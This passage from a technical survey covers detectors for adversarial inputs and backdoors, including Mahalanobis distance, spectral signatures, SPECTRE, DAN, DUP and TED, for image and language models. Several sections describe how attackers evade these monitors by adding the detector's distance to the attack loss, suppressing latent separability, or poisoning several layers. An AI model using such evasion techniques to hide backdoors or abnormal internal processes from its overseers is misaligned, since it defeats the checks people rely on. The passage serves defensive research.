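| Unfamiliar images | Tuned on the same kind | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 90.9% | 70.3% |
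| Scenes (LSUN) | 90.9% | 56.6% |

For networks trained on house numbers, tuning on the wrong anomaly caused a smaller loss, at most a few percentage points. Weights tuned on the single-step attack also transferred well to the Carlini-Wagner attack, where AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.939, but less well to the DeepFool attack, where it fell from 0.916 to 0.781. A defender facing an unknown anomaly cannot tell in advance how large the loss will be. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) drops the learned weighting, citing reports that tuning on one set of anomalies biases a detector toward that set.

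Class labels mattered less than the theory suggested. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the separate Gaussians for each class with a single Gaussian for all the data. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack fell only from 0.857 to 0.812, with weights tuned on a different attack. Leaving out the nine directions in which activations vary most raised it to 0.830. Much of the signal therefore came from departures from the overall pattern of activations, in directions where normal inputs vary less.

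### Attackers who minimize the distance

The Mahalanobis distance has a usable gradient, so an attacker who knows about the detector can add the distance to the loss they minimize. This makes it even easier to attack than a neighbor vote, whose gradient is zero.

Lee and colleagues tested a version of this. They made images from scratch by minimizing the distance to a chosen class mean, either at the last hidden layer or at several layers. The images looked like random noise, and the network assigned them to the chosen class, but the detector could still tell them from real photographs. They concluded that the method was robust, and also argued that an attacker would have trouble getting the means and covariance because computing them requires information about the training data.

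Later evaluations contradict both conclusions. In *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019), an attack that moved adversarial images toward a clean image of another class evaded the Mahalanobis detector up to 80% of the time and the local intrinsic dimensionality detector up to 72% of the time.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a much stronger network, a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The anomalies were CIFAR-10 images, which look similar but show different kinds of object, and the detector separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.980. Fort then altered 128 of the anomalous images to lower their Mahalanobis distance, changing each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. AUROC fell to 0.413, which is worse than chance, so the altered anomalies tended to score as more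 normal than the real normal images. A tiny change to a photograph of a crab, a class the network knew, also gave it a score typical of the anomalies, so an attacker could use the same method to trigger many false alarms.

Mahalanobis distance can also detect another kind of unusual input, though it fails easily. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people could no longer recognize them, while keeping the network's original, correct label at full confidence. In a pilot study, five people identified only about 9% of the images at one of the higher levels of alteration. Detectors based on output confidence flagged none of the images, while a Mahalanobis detector on the last hidden layer flagged all of them at a 5% false-positive rate. This is close to the case that interests safety researchers, because the output looked normal and the anomaly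 was visible only in the activations.

Borji then had the attacker minimize

$\text{classification loss} + \lambda \, d(x')$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $d(x')$ is the Mahalanobis distance of its activation, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. With $\lambda$ at only 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The network still gave the original label every time, and the images were just as heavily altered. A second detector, fitted to different reference images, also caught none of them, so keeping the reference set secret would not have helped. An attack on two layers at once evaded every detector of this type that Borji tried. The original advantage also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, the detector caught only 43% to 50% of the images even when the attacker ignored it.

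### Too few reference inputs

The detector needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which may not exist when the matrix is estimated from a small reference set. With $n$ reference activations of $D$ numbers each and a single mean, the deviations from the mean span at most $n - 1$ directions. For 500 activations of 768 numbers, the size of a BERT layer, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 269 directions, and the formula divides by zero. The true variance in those directions is usually small but positive, and 500 examples are too few to estimate it.

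Having slightly more activations than dimensions allows the inverse to exist but doesn't make it reliable. The estimate fits the accidents of the reference set, so the reference inputs look closer to the mean than new normal inputs do. The average squared distance of the fitted activations is always exactly $D$. If the activations are Gaussian, the expected squared distance of a new normal input is

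$\dfrac{D\,(n + 1)}{n - D - 2}$

For $D = 768$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 3,340, more than four times the value for the fitted inputs. With 15,000 activations it is about 810. A defender who sets the threshold on the inputs used for fitting will therefore get far more false alarms than planned. In one example Borji reports, a detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class was calibrated this way for a 5% false-positive rate but flagged 77% of new normal images.

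The simplest remedies are to set the threshold on held-out inputs and to estimate fewer quantities, for instance by sharing one covariance matrix among all classes, as Lee and colleagues did. Another is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimated matrix with a plain one that has the same variance $v$ in every direction:

$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1 - \rho)\,\Sigma + \rho\, v I$

Here $v$ is the average of the estimated variances, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If the estimated variances are 4 and 0 and $\rho$ is 0.1, they become 3.8 and 0.2, so the matrix has an inverse. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses $\rho$ from the data. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses this method in a Mahalanobis detector for prompts that try to get around a language model's safety training.

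Shrinkage can hide the kind of anomaly that a defender most wants to detect. In the earlier example, a layer has 1,001 numbers, and the last one stays at zero until an abnormal process switches it to 1. On normal inputs, the squared distance averages about 1,000, with a typical deviation of 45. If $\rho$ is 0.01, the last number gets a variance of about 0.01, so the switch adds 100 to the squared distance and AUROC is about 0.94. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the switch adds only 10, and AUROC falls to about 0.56. A defender with few reference inputs can't tell whether a number that stayed constant changes only under an abnormal process or just happened not to vary in those inputs, and has to treat both cases the same way.

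### Relative distance

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, the squared distance adds up contributions from every direction, and most of them may be irrelevant. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with images from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away than normal images in the 120 directions of greatest variance, but about as far away in all the others. Those other directions made up much of the total distance, which made the difference hard to detect.

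Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* fits one more Gaussian to all the data without class labels, and subtracts the squared distance from it:

$\text{RMD}(h) = \min_c \, d_c^2(h) - d_0^2(h)$

where $d_c$ is the distance from class $c$ and $d_0$ the distance from the overall mean. Suppose two equally common classes have means of (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with variance 1 in each direction. Over both classes together, the first number has variance 10 and the second still has variance 1. The point (0, 0) lies in the gap between the classes, while (3, 3) matches one class in the first number and is unusual only in the second. Both have a squared distance of 9 from the nearest class. Their squared distances from the overall mean are 0 and 9.9, so their relative distances are 9 and −0.9. Only the point between the classes now looks anomalous.

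On the CIFAR task, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. It also raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 for recognizing customer requests outside the known categories, using a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned (trained further for the task). After fine-tuning, the plain distance did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.976 for the relative distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the irrelevant variation. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the relative distance becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

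The relative distance was also more robust to Fort's attack, which reduced its AUROC from 0.971 to 0.718. But the subtraction can make unusual mechanisms harder to detect. If the second number in the example almost never changed for normal inputs of either class, (3, 3) would be the real anomaly, and the subtraction would cancel the evidence for it. The relative distance works well when anomalies differ from normal inputs in the same directions as the classes differ from one another, but a new mechanism may change activations in other directions.

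### Normalized activations

Müller and Hein (2025) asked in *Mahalanobis++* why the plain distance worked well on some image models and badly on others that were just as accurate. They compared the real activations with samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length, but in a SwinV2 model the real lengths varied widely both within and between classes. The classes also did not share a common covariance.

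Activation length distorted the scores, because longer activations got larger distances whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images produced short activations and so passed as normal. This also explains an odd earlier finding that the method often missed very simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, which barely activate the network.

Müller and Hein's solution is to divide every activation by its length before fitting the Gaussians, and to do the same with each new input. The vector (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). They tested this on 44 ImageNet models and five sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal images, the share of unfamiliar images that got through was:

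| Method | Missed, average of 44 models |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
| Relative distance, normalized activations | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalized activations | 34.9% |

For the SwinV2 model on one carefully cleaned dataset, normalization reduced misses from 58.2% to 31.3%. It made results slightly worse for three of the 44 models, two of which were vision transformers whose activations already had fairly uniform lengths. The method also cannot detect anomalies that change only an activation's length. Even the best average miss rate in the table is about a third, and the unfamiliar images used in these tests had not been altered by an attacker.

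### Text classifiers and the DAN detector

The method suits language models with moderately sized layers quite well. *How is BERT surprised?* fits one Gaussian per layer to the vectors that BERT and two similar models produce for ordinary English words. Accuracy at picking the ungrammatical sentence from a pair stopped improving once the Gaussians were fitted to about 1,000 sentences, or about 15,000 word vectors. Mixtures of Gaussians and other kinds of covariance matrix did not significantly improve accuracy.

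In the same experiments, different kinds of anomaly raised the distance at different layers. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "the boy eat the sandwich" raised it in earlier layers than semantic errors such as "the house eats the sandwich". Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not raise it at any intermediate layer. In the lowest layers, the distance mostly reflected how rare a word was, so a detector that relies on those layers may flag harmless texts with unusual vocabulary.

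Backdoors in text classifiers also appear at different depths. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, planted six kinds of backdoor in a BERT model that judges whether film reviews are positive. They then measured how well the Mahalanobis distance at each of its 12 layers separated triggered texts from clean ones. These are the AUROCs at four of the layers:

| Backdoor | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
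|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word as trigger | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole sentence as trigger | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RIPPLES, built to survive fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Trigger word's input vector altered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| The same, without training data | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Every backdoor could be detected almost perfectly at some layer, but no layer was best for all of them. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the right layer in advance, and learning layer weights from examples would have the same problem as Lee and colleagues' detector. Chen and colleagues' method, DAN (distance-based anomaly score), instead uses the most anomalous layer for each input.

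DAN assumes that someone has downloaded a model and has a small set of clean texts. At each layer it uses the vector for the marker that BERT places at the start of every text. It fits class means and a shared covariance matrix to 80% of the clean texts, and uses the other 20% to find the mean $m_\ell$ and standard deviation $s_\ell$ of normal distances at each layer. The held-out part is necessary because distances on the fitted texts would be too small. The score of a new text is

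$S(x) = \max_\ell \dfrac{M_\ell(x) - m_\ell}{s_\ell}$

where $M_\ell(x)$ is the squared distance from the nearest class mean at layer $\ell$. Suppose a model has three layers:

| Layer | Normal mean | Normal standard deviation | New text | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 50 | 710 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | 60 | 990 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 1.0 |

The text scores 4.0. The third layer has the largest raw distance and the largest excess over its mean, but distances there vary so much that the excess is weak evidence of an anomaly.

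With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, DAN missed on average 0.5% of triggered texts on the short film reviews used above, 3.1% on longer reviews and 9.5% on tweets. The best competing method, which adds a word to the input and measures how the output changes, missed 9.3%, 13.6% and 18.6%. On four of the backdoors, using only BERT's last layer missed 70% of triggered texts, averaging the normalized distances missed 8.3%, and taking the maximum missed 0.8%. DAN did worse in some cases, missing 30% of triggered tweets for one backdoor and 45% of texts with a sentence trigger in a newer model, DeBERTa.

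Someone who plants a backdoor can also train the model to keep triggered texts close to clean ones. Chen and colleagues tried this with a penalty borrowed from work on images, and DAN still missed only 1.5% of texts with a rare-word trigger and 10.2% with a sentence trigger. The penalty reduced the distances overall, but triggered texts remained far from clean ones in some layers, and DAN caught them because it takes the maximum across layers. This is encouraging because hiding at every layer is harder than hiding at one. However, Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, and they did not design the penalty to counter its use of the maximum. Borji's result on two layers suggests that an attacker who targets several layers directly could do better.

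DAN needs clean labeled texts but no examples of the attack, which makes it a more realistic runtime detector than the version with learned weights. Unlike Topological Evolution Dynamics, it ignores the order of the layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) combined layers by fitting a single Gaussian to the outputs of small classifiers at every layer, and reached an AUROC of 0.95 at flagging untruthful behavior.

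### One ellipse or many neighbors

A Mahalanobis detector keeps only the class means and a covariance matrix per layer, so it doesn't have to store or search the reference activations. But it treats each class as one elliptical cloud and ignores any structure inside it.

Suppose handwritten sevens form two groups, those with a crossbar and those without, centered at −5 and 5 along some direction, with variance 1 within each group. The class mean is then 0 and the overall variance is 26. An input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although almost no sevens produce activations near there. A typical seven at 5 scores 0.98. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest stored examples would detect that the input at 0 has no close neighbors. A vote on the neighbors' labels might miss this, because the nearest examples on both sides would still be sevens.

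But nearest-neighbor detectors don't always do better. In Müller and Hein's comparison, they did worse on average than even the plain Mahalanobis distance. Borji also tried one that compares the angles between activations, and it flagged none of the unrecognizable images that the Mahalanobis detector caught. An activation can be at a small angle to its neighbors and still differ from normal activations along a direction in which they hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance gives such differences extra weight, which an ordinary distance or angle does not.

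## Spectral signatures of poisoned data

Nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis detectors need a trusted reference set. A defender who has gathered training data from many sources may not have one, because any of it could be poisoned. But this defender has all the poisoned examples at once, which a runtime detector never does. A few hundred poisoned examples displaced in the same direction change the shape of a whole class, even though each may look ordinary on its own.

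In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry used this effect to clean poisoned training sets. The "spectrum" in the title is the list of variances of the activations along their main directions, and the signature is the extra variance poisoned examples add.

### Removing the highest scorers

The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activation of every training example at one of the later layers.
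2. For each label, subtract the mean activation $\mu$ of the examples with that label.
3. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, along which these centered activations vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \left( (h_i - \mu) \cdot v \right)^2$, its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have added, and train a new network on the rest.

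Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). An example with the centered activation (5, 10) has a projection onto $v$ of 3 + 8 = 11, so its score is 11² = 121. An example at (−8, 6) is almost as far from the mean, but its projection is −4.8 + 4.8 = 0, so its score is 0.

Tran and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score highly because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's target label. Training therefore strengthens the network's response to the trigger, and this response is large by the later layers.

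They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They drew a pixel, an X or an L on images from one class, labeled them as another class, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. In 20 of 36 runs, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, too few to keep the backdoor working. The trigger produced the attacker's label 74.2% of the time before the removal and 2.0% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data.

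The method also removes many clean images. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 images removed are clean. Accuracy on normal images still stayed at about 92% to 93%. But a high score is not strong evidence that a particular image is poisoned, because every class has a direction of greatest variance and some highest-scoring images, whether or not anyone poisoned it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies the method to medical images, notes that raw scores are not comparable across classes and replaces them with ranks within each class. It then checks whether a second method, which splits each class into two clusters, also places the image in a suspiciously small cluster.

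Simpler measurements did not work, since the poisoned images did not stand out in the raw pixels and the lengths of their activations overlapped heavily with those of clean images. Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class, made by merging cats and dogs into "pets". The method still removed all the poisoned images, which were cars labeled as pets, so variety within a class does not necessarily hide the signature.

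### How large the shift must be

Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class's examples be poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the clean and poisoned activations, the covariance of the whole class is

$\Sigma = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$

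The last term is the signature. A shift of length $d$ adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance along its own direction and nothing in perpendicular directions. The method works when this added variance makes the direction of greatest variance match the shift direction or lie close to it.

Suppose that 5% of the examples are poisoned, and that clean and poisoned activations both have a variance of 1 along the shift and 3 along another direction. The shift then adds $0.0475\,d^2$:

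| Shift $d$ | Variance along the shift | Variance along the other direction | Direction the method uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.19 | 3 | the other one |
| 10 | 5.75 | 3 | the shift |

At a shift of 10, the poisoned examples score about 91 on average and the clean ones about 1.25, so removing the highest-scoring examples removes the poison. At a shift of 5, the method scores examples along a direction unrelated to the trigger, so the 7.5% of the class it removes includes only about 7.5% of the poisoned examples. The two groups are still five standard deviations apart along the shift, so a defender who knew its direction could separate them almost perfectly.

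In this example the changeover happens at a shift of about 6.5. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups, with an error rate below $\varepsilon$ for each, whenever $d^2 \geq 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group. Here that requires a shift of about 19. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method often works at much smaller shifts.

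The measurements in the paper fit the formula. Among clean cat images, the largest variance in any direction was about 207. Adding 500 poisoned car images moved the class mean by 7.34, which implies a shift of about 81 between the two groups. According to the formula, a shift of that size adds about 539 to the variance along its direction. The largest variance rose to about 645.

### One trigger in 100,000 inputs

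The same formula explains why the method does not carry over directly to runtime. Suppose a defender collects 100,000 recent inputs to a deployed model and one of them contains a trigger. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, and a shift of 10 adds only 0.001 to the variance. A variance of 1 estimated from 100,000 inputs is typically off by about 0.0045, so the defender couldn't distinguish the signature from sampling error. The shift would have to be about 447 for the variance along it to exceed that of a direction with variance 3.

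Yet this triggered input is ten standard deviations from the normal mean along the shift, so a Mahalanobis detector with a good reference set could easily flag it in a layer with few dimensions. The spectral method relies on many poisoned examples shifting in the same direction, a pattern that a single input cannot show. It could work at runtime if triggered inputs made up several percent of a batch, but a careful attacker would not use the trigger that often.

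A defender could instead find the direction in the poisoned training set, store it, and project each new input onto it. This is rarely useful, because anyone who has the training set can remove the poison and retrain.

### SPECTRE and the quantum entropy score

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found shifts like the one of length 5 above in most of the attacks they tried. These shifts are large compared with the spread along their own direction, but greater variance in other directions hides them. With 250 CIFAR-10 images poisoned using a single-pixel trigger, the backdoor still worked 88% of the time after they cleaned the data with Tran and colleagues' method.

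Their solution is to *whiten* the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example with a shift of 5, whitening reduces the variance along the other direction from 3 to 1, while the variance along the shift stays at 2.19. The shift direction now has the greatest variance, so the method can find it.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, but the defender doesn't know which ones are clean. The covariance of the whole class includes the signature, so whitening with it would reduce the variance along the shift to 1, as in every other direction, and no direction would stand out. Hayase and colleagues therefore used a *robust* estimator, designed to recover the mean and covariance of a Gaussian even when an attacker has replaced a small fraction of the samples. In one test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed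 123 with the robust estimate and only 37 with the ordinary one.

Robust estimation needs even more data than ordinary estimation. The activations had 4,096 numbers each, and there were only 5,000 clean images per class, so SPECTRE first keeps only the $k$ directions of greatest variance. The shift may be left out if $k$ is too small, and the estimate becomes unreliable if $k$ is too large. In its worst case, SPECTRE removed none of the poison with $k$ fixed at 20 and 4% with $k$ fixed at 100. Hayase and colleagues instead ran the method for many values of $k$ and chose the one with the highest average outlier score after whitening. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case.

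The remaining question is how to score the whitened activations. Projection onto one direction misses poisoned examples that are displaced in several different directions, as happens when they carry different triggers. The length of the whitened activation covers all directions, but it gives equal weight to those in which nothing unusual is happening. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, proposed a compromise, which SPECTRE uses in this form:

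$\tau_i = \dfrac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left( \dfrac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert \tilde\Sigma \rVert_2 - 1} \right)$

Here $\tilde h_i$ is the whitened activation, $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all whitened activations, including the poisoned ones, $\lVert \tilde\Sigma \rVert_2$ is their largest variance in any direction, and $\mathrm{Tr}(Q)$ is the sum of $Q$'s diagonal entries. The matrix $Q$ gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its excess variance, and $\alpha$ controls how fast.

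Suppose the variances after whitening are 3, 2 and 1 in three directions. Their excesses over 1 are 2, 1 and 0, and dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.5 and 0. With $\alpha = 4$ the weights are $e^4$, $e^2$ and $e^0$, or 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. An example displaced by 4 scores 13.9 if the displacement is along the first direction, 1.9 along the second and 0.25 along the third. Projection onto the first direction alone would give the example displaced along the second a score of 0, and length alone would give all three examples the same score.

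The name comes from how Dong and colleagues derived the weights. They looked for weights that favor high-variance directions but are also spread over many directions. They measured the spread with von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics, but the method runs on ordinary computers.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the squared length (divided by $k$), and letting it grow without limit gives the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues compared these extremes with $\alpha = 4$. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal:

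| Trigger pixels | Poisoned images | Length ($\alpha = 0$) | $\alpha = 4$ | Top direction ($\alpha = \infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the last two rows, each poisoned image carried only one of the pixels. SPECTRE reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.2% or less in all nine attacks of this type, which used 125 to 500 poisoned images. Tran and colleagues' method left the rate above 80% in five of the nine.

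With $\alpha = 0$, the quantum entropy score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions, because whitening turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary length. Higher values of $\alpha$ add information about which directions are unusual across the whole collection. A runtime defender with a trusted reference set could whiten new inputs without any robust estimation, then compute $\tilde\Sigma$ from a batch of recent inputs. But when triggers are very rare, the batch contains no useful information about the shift direction, so only the Mahalanobis part can help. Researchers have tried quantum entropy scores on language models trained to behave abnormally in response to a cue.

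### Attacks that suppress the separation

All these methods depend on *latent separability*, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinguishable groups in activation space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave an early sign that this assumption can fail, because its poisoned images overlapped closely with clean images of the target class. Even when the poisoned class was known, Tran and colleagues' method found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and at best it found almost half.

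Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) challenged this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Separation usually appears, they argued, because a backdoored network needs a very strong response to the trigger to override everything else in the image, and because it tends to learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with its ordinary task. They designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that weaken the network's response to the trigger and mix it more with the response to ordinary features, so that the poisoned images scatter instead of forming a cluster. The attacker only has to change some of the training data, whereas earlier attacks that hid the separation required control over the training process.

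Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with six older ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabeled images. These are the shares of those images that four detectors removed:

| Detector | Six older attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, another clustering method | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
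| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

The spectral method removed about 4% of the target class in these tests, so catching 10% or 13% of the poison is only a little better than random removal. SPECTRE had caught nearly all the poison from the older attacks but did no better than chance on one of the new ones. Adap-Blend still succeeded 69% of the time, and Adap-Patch 95%, after cleaning with SPECTRE and retraining.

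The attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabeled images to 1,000, because a pattern that common produces a strong response despite the attacker's precautions. Results also varied with the network and the data. On a VGG-16 network, spectral signatures caught more than half of the poison from both attacks, while SPECTRE caught none. On traffic signs, spectral signatures caught 74% of Adap-Patch but also discarded a quarter of the clean images, and SPECTRE completely missed three of the four older attacks in that test. SPECTRE's near-perfect record on CIFAR-10 therefore depended partly on the dataset.

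When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the linear boundary that best divided poisoned from clean activations, the two groups were still partly separated, although much less than under older attacks. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a trusted reference set provides some of the same information. The results therefore don't settle how well a runtime detector would do. They also concern poisoned training images, and the triggered inputs that an attacker sends later may be easier or harder to recognize. Both attacks have since become test cases for rank tracking.

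For detecting abnormal processes more generally, the most worrying thing about these attacks is how they work. Latent separability is plausible when the backdoor is a separate shortcut with its own strong response. If an attacker can steer training toward a backdoor that shares features with normal classification, there is less of a separate process to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) goes further and shows that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. For example, if many photographs of one dog breed happen to include a red collar, a network may learn to rely on the collar just as it would learn a trigger. Every method of this type therefore needs an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature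 in the training data.

### Spectral methods for language models

Researchers have applied spectral signatures to language models mostly to clean data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that the original method is harder to use on source code than on images, and describes an extension by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi that scores examples along several top directions instead of one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) finds that the commonly used settings are not the best, especially against newer attacks. For computing the activations, CodeBERT worked better with fixed triggers and CodeT5 with adaptive ones, which makes it hard for a defender who doesn't know the trigger to choose between them.

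*From Theory to Practice* (2025) uses the method to filter the worked examples placed in a language model's prompt. It computes the vectors with a small separate text encoder, not with the 7-billion-parameter model that receives the prompt. This takes little compute and can catch unusual text, but it gives no direct evidence about how the larger model processes that text. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data by the spectral entropy of gradients, also before deployment.

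*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to runtime. It detects triggered inputs to a text classifier and then uses them to train the backdoor out of the model. The detector combines two scores and needs a few hundred clean texts.

The first is a Mahalanobis distance. The detector uses the clean texts to find the three layers that best separate the classes, fits a single mean and a shrunken covariance matrix at each, and averages the three distances.

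The second score replaces variation across examples with variation across layers, so it can be computed for a single input. Let $h_1, \dots, h_L$ be one input's activations at successive layers. The detector puts the changes $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ into the rows of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how much the changes extend along each of their main directions. The score is

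$S(x) = \dfrac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$

Suppose a model has three layers with two activations each. If the changes are (2, 0) and (2, 0), all the movement is in one direction, the singular values are 2.83 and 0, and the score is 1. If the changes are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the singular values are 2 and 2, and the score is 0.5. Hu and colleagues expected a trigger to push the activation in one dominant direction, which would give a high score. Reordering the changes wouldn't affect the score, because the singular values don't depend on the order of the rows.

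This score shares little with Tran and colleagues' method beyond the mathematics. It neither looks for nor needs a group of displaced examples. The detector standardizes both scores, then gives the spectral score a weight of only 0.1 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.9.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on BERT, BART and two language models with about 3 billion parameters, using three datasets and four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. The average AUROC was 0.981. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered texts and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. It did worst on short film reviews with BERT, missing 44% of texts with the sentence-structure trigger.

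The spectral score made little difference in 11 of the 12 cases that Hu and colleagues report, changing AUROC by at most 0.012 and sometimes lowering it. In the other case, a rare-word trigger in BART, it raised AUROC from 0.857 to 0.993. The choice of layers mattered more. In the same BART case, using all the layers for the Mahalanobis distance instead of the best three reduced AUROC from 0.993 to 0.747.

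The comparison between DUP and DAN is doubtful, because part of DUP's large apparent advantage may come from how Hu and colleagues calibrated DAN. DAN, the detector that takes the most anomalous layer, missed 48% of triggered texts on average in their tests. For a sentence trigger in BERT on the short film reviews, it missed 95.6% in their tests and 0.3% in those of Chen and colleagues, who invented it. The triggers and training settings were different, but the gap is very large. In six of Hu and colleagues' tests on news articles, DAN flagged every clean text, and in four of those its AUROC was 0.999. In those four tests, DAN ranked the texts almost perfectly, so its threshold was badly set.

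Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which trained the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones at every layer. They tested it only on BERT and measured only the backdoor's success rate after detection and retraining. That rate stayed below 13% for all four triggers, though it rose from 5.8% to 12.3% for the biblical-style trigger. They did not report how many triggered texts the detector caught under this attack, and the attack did not target the spectral score.

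## Topological Evolution Dynamics: tracking neighbor ranks across layers

The defenses that Qi and colleagues defeated all looked for poisoned images at a single late layer. At earlier layers, which respond mostly to shapes and textures, a photograph of a cat with a small trigger still resembles a cat, even if the network labels it "airplane". A photograph of a real airplane usually resembles other airplanes at every layer.

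*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a runtime detector based on this difference. At each layer, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) records how close an input is to the class the network finally chooses. Unlike deep k-nearest neighbors, TED does not add up the results from all layers, and it needs only a small clean reference set instead of the whole training set.

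### The algorithm

TED works as follows:

1. Collect $m$ clean, labeled inputs from each of the $c$ classes, and store their activations at every layer under study.
2. Run the new input through the network and note the predicted class.
3. At each layer, sort the stored inputs by the distance between their activations and the new input's.
4. Record the position of the first stored input that belongs to the predicted class. The list of these positions, one per layer, is the input's rank trajectory.
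5. Compute a trajectory for every reference input in the same way, leaving that input out of its own comparison.
6. Fit a principal component analysis to these normal trajectories, and set a threshold on the resulting anomaly score.

If $R$ is the reference set, $R_{\hat y}$ the part of it that belongs to the predicted class $\hat y$, and $d_\ell$ the distance between activations at layer $\ell$, the rank is

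$K_\ell(x) = 1 + \left|\{ r \in R : d_\ell(x, r) < \min_{s \in R_{\hat y}} d_\ell(x, s) \}\right|$

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues used 20 clean images per class, or 200 in all. The rank can therefore range from 1 to 181. It is 181 when all 180 images of the other classes are closer than any image of the predicted class.

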